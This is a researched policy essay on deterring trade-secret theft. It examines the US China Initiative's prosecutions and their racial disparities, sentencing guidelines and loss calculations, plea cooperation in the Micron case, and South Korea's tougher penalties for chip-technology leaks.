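In November 2018, Attorney General Jeff Sessions announced the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme to prosecute people who stole American technology for China's benefit. The two countries had already imposed tariffs on each other but had not reached an agreement on Chinese trade practices. John Hemann, a former federal prosecutor who tried some of the early cases, later called the focus on Chinese scientists "a shortcut" to solving a tricky policy problem (Queen, 2021, *'Overheated'*, Law360).

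The programme tried to make punishment more certain (*p* in the inequality above) without changing the maximum penalties. According to the Department of Justice's *Attorney General China Initiative Fact Sheet* (2019), the first goal was to identify priority trade-secret cases, give investigators enough resources and resolve the cases promptly. Another was to develop a strategy for "non-traditional collectors", meaning researchers in laboratories, universities and the defence industry whom China had drawn into passing on technology. The remaining goals covered issues ranging from unregistered foreign agents to bribery by Chinese companies.

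### Many cases, few about trade secrets

The fact sheet's list of cases mixes several kinds of crime. It includes an engineer who conspired to export chips with missile uses to China without a licence, and two former CIA officers who conspired with Chinese intelligence. The first indictment under the programme, against Fujian Jinhua and a Taiwanese company that later pleaded guilty, concerned trade secrets belonging to the American chipmaker Micron. From 2019 prosecutors turned to universities. By September 2021 they had indicted 23 academics, but Queen found they had accused only two of economic espionage. Most of the others faced charges over errors on government forms or false statements to investigators.

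Charges of trade-secret theft grew only a little. *Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* (Kim, 2021) counted an average of 13.1 defendants a year under the Act during the Obama administration and 16.3 in the first three years of the Trump administration, a rise of 24%. Much of those three years came before the Initiative. *Red Scare?* (Fang and Li, 2021), a working paper without peer review, used a larger dataset and found almost no change, with 20 defendants a year from 2009 to 2015 and about 21 from 2016 to mid-2021. The pandemic probably lowered the later figure.

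If Kim's 24% rise came entirely from better enforcement, it might have raised a thief's chance of punishment from 5% to 6.2%. In the invented example of the $10 million secret, that increase would cut the punishment needed to deter theft from $90 million to about $73 million, which is still far more than most thieves could expect to lose.

### Defendants and outcomes

*Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”* (Kim, 2018) examined a random sample of Economic Espionage Act (EEA) cases from 1997 to 2015. Kim, a lawyer, inferred defendants' ethnicity from their names because federal court records do not usually state it. People with Chinese names made up 17% of defendants up to 2009 and 52% afterwards, so the increase began almost a decade before the China Initiative. Kim's 2021 study extended the data to 2020 and was produced with the Committee of 100, a Chinese-American leadership organisation that campaigns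 against racial profiling.

| | Kim, 1997–2015 | Kim, 1996–2020 | Fang and Li, 1996–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 136 | 190 | 253 |
| Defendants | 187 | 276 | 419 |
| Theft or other serious crime not proved, Chinese names | 21% | 25% | 30% |
| Same, comparison group | 11% | 11% | 18% |
| Average sentence, Chinese names | 25 months | 27 months | 37 months |
| Same, comparison group | 11 months | 12 months | 25 months |

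Kim's comparison group is defendants with Western names, while Fang and Li's is everyone without a Chinese name, including companies. Kim also counts a case as unproved if it ended only in a conviction for false statements or a similar offense, whereas Fang and Li count only dismissals and acquittals. Fang and Li's average sentences are longer because they include only people who went to prison, while Kim's evidently count probation as zero months.

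The gap in sentences is hard to interpret because neither Kim nor Fang and Li could control for the value of the stolen secrets, which largely determines the recommended sentence. Defendants of Chinese descent may have taken more valuable material. The gap in bail denials is harder to justify. Courts denied bail to 8.2% of defendants of Chinese descent and 1.6% of those with Western names, yet Kim found that only one of the 249 defendants released on bail had fled.

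A gap in dismissals could also have causes other than prejudice, so Fang and Li interpreted it using a model that economists first built to study police searches of cars. A prosecutor gains 1 from each conviction and loses *t* for each case brought. A potential thief gains *v* from an unprosecuted theft and loses *j* if charged. If almost nobody in a group steals, cases against its members are not worth bringing, but once prosecutors stop bringing them, theft becomes worthwhile again. The two sides settle where a share *t* of the group steals and prosecutors charge a member with probability *v*/(*v* + *j*). The conviction rate then also equals *t*. In the model, a lower conviction rate for one group means that prosecutors are willing to bring weaker cases against that group.

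By this test, prosecutors were prejudiced against Chinese defendants. The gap in dismissals was 8.7 percentage points for cases up to 2012 (not statistically significant) and 16.5 points afterwards (significant only at the 10% level). Among US citizens, defendants of Chinese descent were 13 points more likely to have their case end in dismissal or acquittal. This counts against the innocent explanation that prosecutors charge early when they fear a suspect will leave for China, because US citizens have less reason to flee.

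The evidence that cases against Chinese defendants were weaker is fairly good, but how much weaker is uncertain. About 38% of the Chinese defendants had fled or were still awaiting an outcome, compared with 16% of the others. If all the fugitives were guilty, the dismissal rate would be 24% for Chinese defendants and 17% for the others, instead of 30% and 18%. Fang and Li point out that an innocent person who expects unfair treatment might also flee.

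Fang and Li also compared the share prices of 117 listed victims with those of similar firms in the same industry. In a 20-day window around the filing of charges, victims' shares fell by about 3% relative to the matched firms. The fall was 2% in cases with Chinese defendants and 4% in the others, which Fang and Li attribute to investors expecting the cases against Chinese defendants to collapse. The share-price results are weaker evidence than the court outcomes. Searle and Vivian found almost no average reaction to such news. In Fang and Li's data, victims' shares rose by 18.8% when a case ended in dismissal. That rise is about six times the average fall at filing, so it is hard to explain as investors correcting an earlier mistake.

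### Why professors faced fraud charges

Rowe (2023), in *Academic Economic Espionage?*, examined the court files of 11 professors, ten of them charged during the Initiative. Prosecutors charged none of them under the Economic Espionage Act. Many had links to Chinese talent programmes, which pay scientists abroad to bring their expertise to China. Joining one is not necessarily illegal, but American funding agencies require researchers to disclose foreign support. Charles Lieber, the chairman of Harvard's chemistry department, concealed payments from China, including over $1 million for a laboratory there. A jury convicted him of making false statements and tax offences.

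Rowe argues that universities lack the habits of secrecy that espionage cases depend on. Academics build careers by publishing, and only 3% of the EEA cases Kim studied alleged theft from academic or government research institutions. When a company suspects theft, it often reports the matter to the FBI, explains the technology and hands over evidence from its own lawsuit. Most of the cases Rowe studied began with funding agencies such as the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which were concerned about undisclosed money, and none began with universities. Hidden income is also much easier to prove than the theft of a secret.

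Prosecutors who lack the owner's help can mistake one technology for another, as they did in the case of Xiaoxing Xi, a physicist at Temple University. In 2015, before the Initiative, they accused him of sending China the blueprints of a proprietary "pocket heater". They dropped the charges after learning that the blueprints were for a different device, whose design was public.

These charges could deter professors from hiding payments from China, but they did much less to deter the transfer of research. A professor who disclosed the payments could avoid prosecution and, if the university and the funding agency agreed, keep sharing the same results. The Justice Department had more success with theft charges in industry and hospitals. For example, a married couple who worked at a children's hospital in Ohio pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets about a method for isolating exosomes, tiny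 particles that cells release.

### Failed cases and the end of the programme

In July 2020 the Justice Department announced charges against visiting scientists for allegedly hiding their links to the Chinese military on visa applications, but it dropped the cases a year later. Defence lawyers had obtained an internal report in which two FBI analysts called the visa question an "unreliable indicator" of deception, and even less useful as a sign of technology transfer. Another FBI report judged that the visa cases probably had "minimal impact" on technology transfer. Only two of the visa cases had possible connections to trade secrets.

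The case against Anming Hu, an engineering professor at the University of Tennessee, also failed. The FBI first suspected him of spying because of an agent's Google search, and prosecutors then charged him with fraud and false statements over NASA funding. After a mistrial, a judge acquitted him in September 2021, finding that no rational jury could convict him.

Queen reported that by September 2021, more of the academic cases had ended in dismissal than in conviction. Two years later, Rowe counted eight convictions among the 11 professors in her smaller group. The correct count is probably seven, because one of the remaining defendants had gone to China and never stood trial. The two accounts are compatible, since several convictions came after September 2021 and Rowe's group did not include the visa cases.

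Failed cases can weaken deterrence even when prosecutors also catch more thieves. Fang and Li's model assumes that innocent people lose nothing when prosecutors charge them. Suppose instead that someone who steals nothing still has a chance *f* of punishment. Theft then pays if

*qG* > *c* + (*p* − *f*)*S*

because staying honest no longer guarantees safety. If thieves faced a 10% chance of punishment and honest researchers a 4% chance (both invented), the threat would deter no better than a 6% chance with no false accusations. The true risk to honest researchers must have been far below 4%, given how few academics prosecutors charged. But people respond to the risk they perceive, and even a failed prosecution was a severe punishment. Hu's university fired him, Xi lost his chairmanship and much of his funding, and two of the visiting scientists spent more than a year in jail.

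The cases may also have made real thefts harder to detect. Kim's first study argues that punishing researchers for false statements discourages loyal Asian Americans from talking to investigators. The second FBI report acknowledged that the visa inquiry had probably damaged the bureau's "delicate yet valuable relationship" with some universities, whose staff are well placed to notice suspicious behaviour.

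In July 2021, 90 members of Congress demanded an internal investigation into wrongful targeting of people of Asian descent. The Justice Department ended the Initiative in February 2022, under Matthew Olsen, the new head of its National Security Division. Rowe quotes him as saying the department had heard that the prosecutions and "the public narrative they create" could produce a chilling atmosphere for scientists.

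### Scientists who left or lost their jobs

John Demers, Olsen's predecessor, said in December 2020 that about 1,000 researchers had fled the United States since the visa arrests began that summer. He regarded this as a success, but the figure is an official's estimate and does not measure how many of them were spies. Some would have left anyway during the pandemic. Juan Tang, a cancer researcher and one of the accused, was already packing to go home when the FBI arrived.

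The NIH's inquiries into foreign ties also led about a dozen scientists to resign or lose their posts by October 2019, according to Rowe. A June 2020 article in Science, cited in the foreword to Kim's 2021 study, put the number at 54. Some had broken disclosure rules, so mistaken suspicion doesn't explain all of the departures. To measure how much research the country lost, one would have to go beyond these counts and compare the publications of scientists who worked with Chinese colleagues and similar scientists who didn't, before and after 2018.

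### Did theft fall?

The Justice Department expected its cases to deter others. After a court sentenced Kevin Mallory, one of the former CIA officers, to 20 years in prison, Demers said that his case and two others would "deliver the stern message" that intelligence veterans had no business working with China. Andrew Lelling, the chief federal prosecutor in Massachusetts and a member of the Initiative's steering committee, said of the NIH's letters about foreign ties that "you want a little bit of fear out there" to make people aware of how serious the problem was.

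The strongest argument for the China Initiative is that it disrupted recruitment. Talent programmes gave China a way to find and pay people with access to valuable research, and several people who stole industrial secrets had applied to these programmes or won awards from them. Once failing to disclose a contract could lead to prison, cautious scientists had reason to refuse one, including any whom a recruiter might later have asked to steal. The Justice Department also believed that China's army had planted agents in universities. If it was right, each researcher who left could have been a spy.

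That argument is plausible, but nobody can check it against a count of thefts. Fang and Li did not test it. They write that further investigation is warranted into whether the department was pursuing Chinese defendants to deter future theft. The Cato Institute's Nowrasteh (2021), in *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration*, complained that the department had offered many anecdotes but little or no verifiable data on its cases against Chinese spies. He identified 1,485 people who had spied on American soil between 1990 and 2019, and universities were the victims in only 0.3% of cases. Most cases involved offences against the government, many of them illegal arms exports, so the universities' share would be larger among trade-secret thefts alone. Universities may also have missed thefts that a company would have noticed. Even so, campuses were an odd focus if the aim was to catch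 as many thieves as possible.

The Justice Department also publicized cases unevenly, issuing press releases about 83% of EEA defendants with Chinese names and 51% of those with Western names. If press releases deter theft, they probably did less to deter people stealing for American companies, who made up 42% of defendants in Kim's data.

Departures are an especially poor measure of success, because researchers who leave take their knowledge with them. In the foreword to Kim's study, Gary Locke, a former US ambassador to China, recalls the case of the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen. During the anti-communist campaigns of the 1950s, American officials accused Qian of communist sympathies but never charged him. He left for China in 1955 and became known as the father of Chinese rocketry.

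## Prison terms and plea cooperation in US cases to 2025

The China Initiative aimed to prosecute more trade secret thieves, but judges still set their prison terms. Five defendants convicted between 2012 and 2025 received terms from three months to 20 years. The recommended term in such cases depends heavily on a loss figure, which may include losses the victim never suffered.

### How a loss becomes a prison term

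Federal judges start from the Sentencing Guidelines, which give each crime an offence level and combine it with the defendant's criminal record to produce a sentencing range in months. Judges must work out the range but can sentence above or below it. Guideline 2B1.1 covers trade-secret theft and economic espionage, along with embezzlement and fraud.

Under the U.S. Sentencing Commission's rules, the sentencing calculation for trade secret theft starts at offense level 6. The court adds two levels if the thief knew or intended that the secret would leave the United States. If the thief knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government, the court instead adds four levels and raises the total to 14 if it is still lower. The Commission's 2009 manual added only two levels for intending to benefit a foreign government or knowing that the theft would do so, which fits Toren's complaint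 that prosecutors gained little by proving this. The Commission increased the number of levels after Congress passed a law on the subject in 2012.

The financial loss can add up to 30 levels. Suppose someone with no criminal record steals a manufacturing process for a foreign government. The table compares the result if nobody can prove a loss with the result if the court finds a loss of $10 million.

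| | No provable loss | $10 million, rules to October 2026 | $10 million, rules from November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Increase for loss | 0 | 20 | 18 |
| Increase for a foreign government | 4, then up to the minimum of 14 | 4 | 4 |
| Offence level | 14 | 30 | 28 |
| Range before reductions | 15–21 months | 97–121 months | 78–97 months |
| Range after a guilty plea and a clean record | 6–12 months | 57–71 months | 46–57 months |

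The last row includes reductions of two or three levels for pleading guilty and two more for having no record. Most first offenders have been able to claim the second reduction since November 2023. Every column describes the same theft, but under the older rules a finding of loss makes the recommended term about six times as long.

The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026), which take effect on 1 November unless Congress objects, raise the thresholds in the loss table to reflect inflation of 36% since 2014. A loss would have to exceed $15 million, rather than $9.5 million, to add 20 offense levels. The Commission's *Inflationary Adjustment* (2026) explains that a given dollar loss now represents somewhat less harm. The law firm Steptoe, in *The Inflation Adjustment 2026 Sentencing Amendments Explained* (2026), expects lower sentences in many financial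 cases and notes that the Commission put off more ambitious reforms.

Losses of $10 million are rare among the theft and fraud cases sentenced under §2B1.1. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Number of Sentenced Individuals in Each §2B1.1 Loss Table Category* covers 4,767 people sentenced under that guideline in fiscal 2025. About 5% had caused or intended losses above $9.5 million, and 10% had no increase for loss. Fang and Li's data include about 20 trade-secret defendants a year, who would make up less than 0.5% of that group, so the totals are almost no guide to losses in trade-secret cases.

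### Putting a price on the theft

A thief who copies a file leaves the owner with the original, so the owner may not lose money, at least at first. The sentencing guideline therefore uses the actual loss or the loss the thief intended, whichever is greater. Since 2015, intended loss has meant the financial harm the defendant "purposely sought to inflict". Such a purpose is hard to prove because most thieves are thinking about their own gain.

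Lifhits (2024), in *Sentencing Economic Espionage in an Era of Great Power Competition*, describes how courts have struggled to calculate the loss from these thefts. Yihao Pu took trading algorithms from financial firms. The first judge put the loss at $12 million, the cost of developing the files. That gave a sentencing range of 87–108 months, but the judge sentenced him to 36. An appeals court rejected the figure because nobody had shown that Pu intended the firms to lose that much. At the second sentencing, both sides agreed that there was no loss, and he got 18 months.

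The gap was even wider in the case of Yu Xue, a GlaxoSmithKline scientist who set up a drug company in China with Chinese government support. Prosecutors put the loss at more than $550 million, while her lawyers put it at zero. The prosecutors' figure would have added 30 offense levels, enough on its own to push the sentencing range past the ten-year legal maximum. The judge set the loss at zero and sentenced her to eight months, and an appeals court upheld the loss finding.

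Other judges have estimated the profits a victim might lose to a new competitor. Xiaorong You stole formulas for can coatings, and a court assumed that her planned company would win all the business of Chinese-owned can makers, at $17.4 million a year for seven years. It sentenced her to 14 years, but an appeals court threw out the sentence because the market estimates were speculative and the judge had counted sales instead of profits. If a court cannot estimate the loss, it can use the thief's gain, as one did when it sentenced Walter Liew to 15 years in 2014.

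This uncertainty is a problem for deterrence, because an engineer deciding whether to copy files can hardly predict what a court will conclude. Prosecutors and defence lawyers were more than $550 million apart in valuing Xue's theft, and appeals courts rejected the figures that trial judges had accepted for Pu and You.

### From three months to 20 years

| Defendant | Year convicted | Offence | Prison term |
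|---|---|---|---|
| Suibin Zhang | 2012 | Trade-secret theft | 3 months |
| Peter Kisang Kim | 2022 | Trade-secret theft | 8 months |
| Hao Zhang | 2020 | Economic espionage and trade-secret theft | 18 months |
| Chenguang Gong | 2025 | Trade-secret theft | 46 months |
| Yanjun Xu | 2021 | Attempt and conspiracy to commit both offences | 240 months |

Suibin Zhang worked for a customer of the chip company Marvell and could log in to Marvell's secure database. The day after he accepted a job at Marvell's main competitor, he began downloading Marvell's trade secrets. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California reports in *Former Silicon Valley Engineer Will See Prison After Conviction* that the judge hoped three months in prison would send a "strong deterrent message". The guilty verdict came seven years after the theft, which must have weakened the deterrent.

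Kim copied more than 500 files before leaving the chipmaker Broadcom, then consulted them while working for a Chinese start-up that hoped to compete with Broadcom. He pleaded guilty to three of 18 counts, the same office reported in *Former Broadcom Engineer Sentenced To Eight Months In Prison*.

Hao Zhang and a colleague stole designs for the filters that phones use to separate radio signals, and took them to a joint venture with a company owned by Tianjin University. Prosecutors said in *Chinese Citizen Sentenced For Economic Espionage, Theft Of Trade Secrets, And Conspiracy* that the university knew about the secrets and guided the pair. A judge found Zhang guilty on 26 counts, 12 of them for economic espionage, and sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

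Gong admitted one count of ordinary trade secret theft and received a sentence more than twice as long. He had transferred over 3,600 files, including blueprints for sensors that detect missile launches. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Central District of California said in *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison* that the company's secrets were worth hundreds of millions of dollars. With a loss of $200 million, the sentencing guideline range would have been at least 70–87 months, even after reductions for a guilty plea and a clean record. The judge must have found a smaller loss or sentenced him below the range.

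These cases are too few and too different to show what judges respond to, but they show that a high value doesn't guarantee a long sentence. The former chief executive of JHL Biotech received a year and a day in a case involving more than $101 million (Lee 2022, *Recent Trade Secret Cases Show Sentencing Disparities*).

Xu's 20-year sentence was exceptional. He was an officer of China's Ministry of State Security who targeted the engine maker GE Aviation. The court estimated the intended loss at $50 million by assuming that a Chinese competitor would take 1% of GE Aviation's global business. Police arrested him in April 2018, when he travelled to Belgium to meet a GE engineer who was secretly working with the FBI.

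In November 2024 the United States reportedly released Xu in an exchange that brought home three Americans held in China. He had spent less than seven years in custody, about a third of his 20-year sentence. China also got back Ji Chaoqun, a former student in Chicago whom an American jury had convicted of working as an agent for Xu's ministry. People who help an intelligence service may therefore benefit from such exchanges too. If intelligence officers expect their government to bargain for them, a 20-year sentence deters them less than it would an ordinary engineer. A long sentence may also make a prisoner more valuable in a trade.

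### Are the terms too short?

Lifhits argues that people who steal for China's benefit often get sentences that are too light, because the sentencing guidelines focus on a company's financial loss when the main harm is to national security. For example, Shan Shi tried to obtain secrets about a buoyant foam used in offshore drilling, which also has military uses. He had marketed the technology to the Chinese army. The court based its loss figure on the foam's commercial market, not its military value, and the judge sentenced him to 16 months, far below the recommended 78–97.

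A missing loss figure can also make the sentencing range too low. Haitao Xiang pleaded guilty to conspiring to commit economic espionage after taking an algorithm from the agricultural company Monsanto, which could not give a precise figure for its loss. His offence level was 12 (the minimum of 14, less two levels for the plea), so the range was 10–16 months. The judge thought this far too low and sentenced him to 29 months.

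Lifhits would remove loss from the calculation. Her proposed guideline starts at about level 20 for anyone who steals a secret to send it abroad and adds roughly ten levels if the theft is meant to help a foreign government. It adds more levels for secrets from sectors that China has made a priority. Any theft meant to help a foreign government would therefore reach at least about level 30, which carries 97–121 months, the same range as in the $10 million example under the older rules.

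She is right that a company's loss is a poor measure of what a rival military gains. But Searle and Vivian found that the value of stolen secrets varies widely, so a nearly uniform penalty would also be a poor measure. If the recommended term is about eight years whatever the secret is worth, a thief who has already decided to steal has little reason to leave the most valuable files alone.

Defence lawyers make the opposite criticism of the loss table. In *Sentencing Memorandum*, Olmos and Wu (2025) argue on behalf of an engineer, Liming Li, that the table recommends disproportionately long terms. The Commission based the first version on 10,000 earlier cases, but it left out the roughly half that had ended in probation and set terms above the average for the rest. Later revisions raised the range for a first offender who caused a $20 million loss from 24–30 months to 78–97 months, starting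 in 2001. Judges often disagree with the results. In 2012 they went below the range for more than 47% of people convicted of federal fraud and above it for only 2.3%.

Li kept his former employer's files and opened them after he left. Both sides agreed on a loss of about $206,582, of which $17,675 was the employer's cost of investigating him. The loss looks odd because the rest was his pay from a Chinese maker of chains and bearings. His lawyers, Olmos and Wu, who were seeking a short sentence, say there was no evidence that he gave the files to that company or used them directly in his work there. The loss added ten offense levels and produced a sentencing range of 8–14 months after reductions.

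Neither Lifhits nor the two lawyers offer evidence on how many thefts a longer or shorter term would prevent. If a thief has a 5% chance of punishment, raising the term from 15 to 97 months increases the expected time in prison from about 23 days to nearly five months. This increase in *pS* is much larger than doubling the short sentences in Searle's data would bring. It would matter less if people respond weakly to the length of a sentence, as the research on severity suggests. An engineer may also lose his career with either sentence.

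Lifhits adds that longer terms would keep offenders from stealing again while they are in prison. This seems a small benefit, because few companies would give a convicted trade-secret thief access to their files anyway. The law firm Baker Donelson writes in *US Sentencing Commission Approves Sweeping Guideline Amendments* that the 2026 changes reflect findings that most white-collar defendants are unlikely to reoffend and that deterring such crime often doesn't require long prison terms. Those findings concern white-collar crime in general, which is mostly fraud, not theft for a foreign state.

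### Shorter sentences in return for evidence

Prosecutors can ask for a lighter penalty for a defendant who helps them convict others. Olmos and Wu cite a study of major white-collar cases in the federal district that includes Manhattan. Prison terms below the recommended range were about 90% shorter than the range's minimum when prosecutors supported the reduction, and 50–70% shorter when they did not.

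Plea deals that require cooperation reduce the severity of punishment for one thief to make it more certain for another. Suppose that two partners each have a 5% chance of being caught and face 100 months in prison. If neither would ever inform on the other, each can expect five months on average. If instead whoever is caught first gives evidence, serves only 10 months and sends the other to prison for 100, each has roughly a 5% chance of serving 10 months and a 5% chance of serving 100, or about 5.5 months on average. The expected term rises only slightly, but the chance of going to prison almost doubles, to nearly 10%. If certainty deters more than severity, these deals should therefore deter more theft. Partners who know about them also have reason to distrust each other, which makes a joint theft harder to arrange.

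The result is different if one partner lives in a country that will not extradite him. The insider in the United States can still trade evidence for a 10-month term, so his expected punishment falls from five months to half a month. His partner's stays at zero as long as the partner does not travel. Prosecutors may learn a lot from the insider, and officials can use what he tells them to support sanctions or export restrictions, but the deal weakens prison as a deterrent.

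In many state-linked cases, prosecutors can arrest only some of the people they charge. They charged Hao Zhang and five others, for example, but could arrest only Zhang, when he flew to Los Angeles in 2015. Intelligence officers have even less reason to cooperate than other defendants, because an officer who tells US authorities what he knows may lose his chance of a prisoner exchange.

### The Micron case

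The best-known deal of this kind involved companies. In 2018 prosecutors charged the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC, the Chinese state-owned chipmaker Fujian Jinhua and three individuals with stealing memory-chip designs from Micron. According to the indictment, a former president of Micron's Taiwanese subsidiary joined UMC in 2015, recruited former colleagues who brought Micron's secrets with them, and then arranged for UMC to develop memory technology that Fujian Jinhua would fund and put into production. Prosecutors valued the secrets at between $400 million and $8.75 billion.

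UMC pleaded guilty in October 2020 to one count of trade-secret theft. It agreed to pay a $60 million fine and help prosecute Fujian Jinhua, and prosecutors dropped the more serious charges, including conspiracy to commit economic espionage. The fine was about 1% of UMC's revenue that year and at most 15% of the value prosecutors had put on the secrets. UMC also paid Micron an undisclosed sum in 2021 to settle their civil dispute.

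The plea made UMC's punishment certain. It may also have encouraged other companies, particularly those that do business in the United States, to check what new employees bring with them. But a fine of that size would be a poor deterrent if the theft was worth hundreds of millions of dollars to UMC.

UMC's cooperation did not lead to the conviction of Fujian Jinhua, the Chinese partner that prosecutors said was meant to benefit. In February 2024, after a trial without a jury, Judge Maxine Chesney acquitted Fujian Jinhua, finding insufficient proof that it had misappropriated Micron's secrets. UMC's admission that its own employees had done wrong did not establish what Fujian Jinhua had done or known. The heaviest American penalty on Fujian Jinhua remained the loss of its American suppliers, which the Commerce Department had imposed in 2018, before the verdict.

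None of the three individuals had appeared in a US court by the time of the acquittal, and the United States has no extradition treaty with Taiwan. The three were probably best placed to explain what Fujian Jinhua knew, but prosecutors had no means of imprisoning them and so could not offer shorter sentences in return for cooperation.

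## Heavier penalties for chip secrets in South Korea and Taiwan

The United States has not raised its maximum prison terms for trade-secret theft since 1996. South Korea and Taiwan, which depend much more on a few chipmakers, have toughened their penalties sharply in the past few years. South Korea's police publish yearly counts of the leaks they uncover, which allows a rough comparison of leaks before and after the penalties changed.

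### South Korea's new rules

South Korean law gives extra protection to "national core technologies", which include Samsung's methods for making memory chips. Anyone who takes one abroad faces at least three years in prison (Chambers, *Trade Secrets 2025*, 2025), but most offenders used to avoid prison. The sentencing guidelines recommended one to three and a half years in a standard case (The Korea Times, 2024), a range mostly below the legal minimum. Prosecutors also had to prove that a suspect intended to leak the secret, a requirement the trade ministry blamed for acquittals in about 30% of cases (Taipei Times, 2023).

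In March 2024 the sentencing commission of South Korea's Supreme Court raised the standard sentence for taking core technology abroad to three to seven years in prison, with up to 18 years in the worst cases. The maximum recommended sentence for taking other industrial technology abroad rose from nine years to 15, Asia Business Daily reported. The commission also recommended that a clean record should no longer be a main reason for leniency, which could affect many engineers. Judges can still depart from the guidelines if they explain why. The new ranges apply to cases prosecuted from July 2024.

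An amended South Korean law that took effect in July 2025 raised the maximum fine for leaking core technology from 1.5 billion won (about $1.1 million) to 6.5 billion won. The offence now requires knowledge rather than intent, according to *South Korea Moves to Strengthen Protection of National Core Technologies* (2025). The higher fine makes punishment more severe, and punishment should also be more certain because knowledge is easier to prove than intent.

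### Few suspects go to prison

South Korean courts decided 143 technology-leak cases at first instance in 2025. They imposed prison terms in 27 (19%), suspended sentences in 73 and fines in 26, and acquitted the defendants in 13. 권, 박 and 박 reported these Justice Ministry figures in the Herald Business newspaper (*산업기술 유출자 60.1%가 무죄·집행유예*) and criticised the courts for leniency. The share of cases ending in acquittal or a suspended sentence was 57% in 2021 and 60% in 2025. But the share ending in a suspended sentence rose from 29% to 51%, so acquittals must have fallen from 28% to 9%. Courts had become much more likely to convict, though they usually didn't send people to prison. Some of these cases probably began before the new guidelines applied.

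Over five years, prosecutors indicted only 18.7% of suspects, according to 박 and 박, in *기술유출 사건 5건 중 4건은 ‘기소조차 안했다’*. If 19% of those indicted went to prison, a suspect's chance of prison would be about 3.5%. Raising the prison term from two years to five would then increase a suspect's expected time in prison from about 26 days to about two months. These estimates apply only to people the authorities have already identified. The risk is probably higher for someone who takes core technology abroad, because the averages include many disputes between domestic companies.

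Punishment is also slow, because a final ruling usually takes four to five years. A vice-president at one of SK Hynix's suppliers passed chip-making technology to a Chinese competitor, and his 18-month sentence became final in June 2025, seven years after the offence.

A study by South Korea's Judicial Policy Research Institute found an acquittal rate of 29.8% in first-instance trials under the industrial-technology law over five years, against 3.1% for all crimes. 권 and 박 report in *일반 형사사건과 동일 취급…전담 재판부 신설해야* that proposed remedies include specialist courts and sentencing guidelines based on the victim's loss or the thief's gain, as in the United States. Specialist judges might well help, but the American experience suggests that under a loss-based guideline the two sides would also dispute the amount of the loss.

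Courts also acquit when they think a company protected its secrets badly. One retired shipbuilding engineer downloaded 52 confidential documents about liquefied natural gas carriers and later earned 1 billion won advising two Chinese shipyards. In 2023 a court acquitted him, partly because his confidentiality agreement did not name the specific technology, according to 박 in *中에 LNG선 기술 빼돌려도 무죄*. Small and medium-sized firms, which often have weaker security, were the victims in 155 of the 179 cases that police recorded in 2025.

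The Supreme Court has since interpreted trade secrets more broadly. 김 (2026) reports in *반도체 영업자료 중국 경쟁사에 유출* that, in a case about semiconductor sales files that went to a Chinese competitor, the court held that material can qualify as a secret even if most employees could open it on the company network.

### Samsung's memory process and CXMT

Samsung spent 1.6 trillion won developing a process for 18-nanometre DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones. In September 2016 an engineer named Park allegedly copied the process specifications by hand onto 12 pages and smuggled them out. A log of copied files would not have recorded this. The process reached ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), a Chinese chipmaker that now has about 5% of the world market, according to 유 (2026), *‘수십조원 피해’ 메모리 기술 유출, 고작 징역 6년4개월*. Interpol has issued a notice seeking Park.

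Two former Samsung employees who joined CXMT received long sentences. Kim, who headed its first development division, was sentenced to seven years in prison in February 2025, reduced to six on appeal. The Supreme Court ordered a retrial, ruling that acquiring, using and disclosing a trade secret are separate crimes (LexBlog). Prosecutors then asked for 20 years, but in April 2026 the retrial court imposed six years and four months and a fine of 200 million won (The Straits Times, *Ex-Samsung engineer handed 6-year jail sentence in South Korea over China leak*).

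Jeon, who oversaw equipment investment, got seven years the same week. An appeals court cut his sentence to five years in autumn 2026, partly because he had testified in another case about CXMT. That is still well above the old standard range. Other former Samsung employees are on trial.

CXMT paid Jeon about 2.9 billion won (roughly $2 million) over six years. Five years in prison might outweigh that sum for an engineer who expected to be caught. But the payment was less than 0.2% of what Samsung had spent on the process, so CXMT could have offered far more. According to Reuters' *Former Samsung researcher jailed for leaking chip technology to Chinese firm* (2026), CXMT planned to raise 29.5 billion yuan ($4.3 billion) by selling shares in Shanghai.

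Jeon also testified that CXMT's chief executive at the time had threatened to report Korean employees to the South Korean government if they refused to hand over Samsung's process recipes (Korea JoongAng Daily's *Ex-Samsung employee's chip leak sentence cut on appeal*). If so, heavier penalties could strengthen such threats and make it harder for an engineer who has already broken the law to stop. However, Jeon was seeking a shorter sentence, so he had reason to present himself as a victim of coercion.

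### What the police counts show

The yearly totals come from SBS's *경찰 '첨단기술 유출' 수사인력 79명 보강*, a report on a police plan to add 79 investigators. The totals cover leaks to both domestic and foreign companies.

| Period | Cases uncovered | Change in penalties |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 89 | |
| 2022 | 104 | |
| 2023 | 149 | |
| 2024 | 123 | Tougher guidelines for cases prosecuted from July |
| 2025 | 179 | New law from 22 July |
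| January–July 2026 | 68 | |

Total cases rose by 46% between 2024 and 2025. Overseas leaks rose from 9 in 2021 to 27 in 2024 and 33 in 2025. Part of the increase since 2021 appears because that year had unusually few cases. Police had uncovered 135 cases of all kinds in 2020, and 75 overseas cases over five years, or about 15 a year, according to Asia Business Daily's *Police Launch Special Crackdown on 'Industrial Technology Overseas Leakage Offenders'*.

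Better detection explains some of the rest. The police began assigning technologies to specialised teams in 2023 and told investigators to look for cases in the field instead of waiting for victims to report them. They credited this work for the record number of overseas cases in 2024 (Asia Business Daily's *Police Seize Record Number of Overseas Technology Leaks This Year*). They also ran a 100-day crackdown from late July 2025. Because the police were searching harder, a rise in recorded cases is weak evidence that theft rose.

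At the pace of the first seven months of 2026, police would uncover about 117 cases in the year, a third fewer than in 2025. That drop would be consistent with the new law deterring thieves, but the comparison is unfair because the 2025 total includes the crackdown. Another crackdown late in 2026 could close much of the gap. Police also count cases when they solve them, sometimes years after the theft, so a proper test would sort cases by the date of the theft.

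The most interesting sign of deterrence is the changing mix of cases. The heaviest penalties apply to leaks of national core technologies, so if penalties deter, those leaks should have fallen relative to others, and they did. Police found 11 overseas leaks of core technology in 2024, according to Asia Business Daily's *Police Record 'Highest Ever Arrests' for Overseas Technology Leaks*, and 8 core-technology leaks in 2025, while all other cases rose from 112 to 171. More investigators would normally find more of both kinds.

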